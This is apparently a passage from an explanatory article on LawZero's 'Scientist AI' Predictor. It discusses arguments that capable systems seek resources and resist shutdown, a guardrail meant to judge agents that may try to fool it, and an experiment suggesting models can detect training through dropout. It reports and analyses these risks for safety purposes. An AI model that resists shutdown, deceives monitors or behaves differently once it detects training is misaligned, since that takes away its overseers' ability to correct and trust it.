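Steve Omohundro, Stuart Russell and others have long argued that any capable system with a lasting goal will tend to seek resources and resist being shut down, because both help with almost any goal, possibly including accurate prediction. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor's training rewards agreement with fixed records, and power over the world cannot improve that agreement. They would also give the Predictor no memory from one question to the next, which makes long-term plans harder to carry out. Their reply is convincing about what training rewards, but, as with the two forecasting rules that fit past records equally well, it does not establish what a network will do when its answers can affect events.

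Other critics doubt that a system which only predicts could compete with agents that run experiments and use tools. The team responds by putting the acting into the Scaffold, whose code people can read, and having the Predictor judge each proposed step. But the team leaves the safety of agents built this way to future work, and warns that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure to steer that the design is meant to avoid.

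The paper leaves several other dangers out of its scope. People could misuse an honest Predictor. Too little data or computing power could lead it to make harmful, uncoordinated mistakes. Attackers could write questions designed to fool it, and several Predictors might interact in ways that the bound for a single Predictor does not cover.

These exclusions matter for LawZero's plans. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. The guardrail would have to judge the actions of an agent that may be trying to fool it, and the bound does not cover attempts to fool the Predictor. According to TRT World, Bengio told reporters at LawZero's launch that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If so, it may need as much computing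 power as the leading models do.

In announcing the paper, LawZero claimed that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The paper supports the weaker claim that, if its assumptions hold, the training that makes the Predictor accurate also makes coordinated deception unlikely. There is still a trade-off, because the guardrail will sometimes withhold an accurate answer that somebody needed.

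### Experiments so far

The formal paper reports no experiments. In late October 2026, LawZero's *Recherche*, the French version of its research page, listed one experimental paper, which did not test a Predictor. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models, which had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances was dropout, a common training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. The researchers therefore discuss whether a model could detect that it is in training, which would matter for any safety case that relies on the model behaving the same way afterwards. The page omits even the 2026 safety paper, so LawZero or others may have published relevant experiments elsewhere.

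LawZero had about 40 staff in July, and governments have since promised it much more support. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report from September, says Canada will put 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros into a joint project on Scientist AI. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said the Montreal researchers were still building the system.

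Some of the argument could be tested long before a full system exists. Researchers could train thousands of small networks on the paper's example of the moving number and count how many drive the number towards a particular value. Suppose that, among networks with similar losses, 3 in 1,000 did this before training and 30 in 1,000 afterwards. Training would then have made such networks ten times as common, so $C_{\text{bad}}$ for that small problem would be at least 10.
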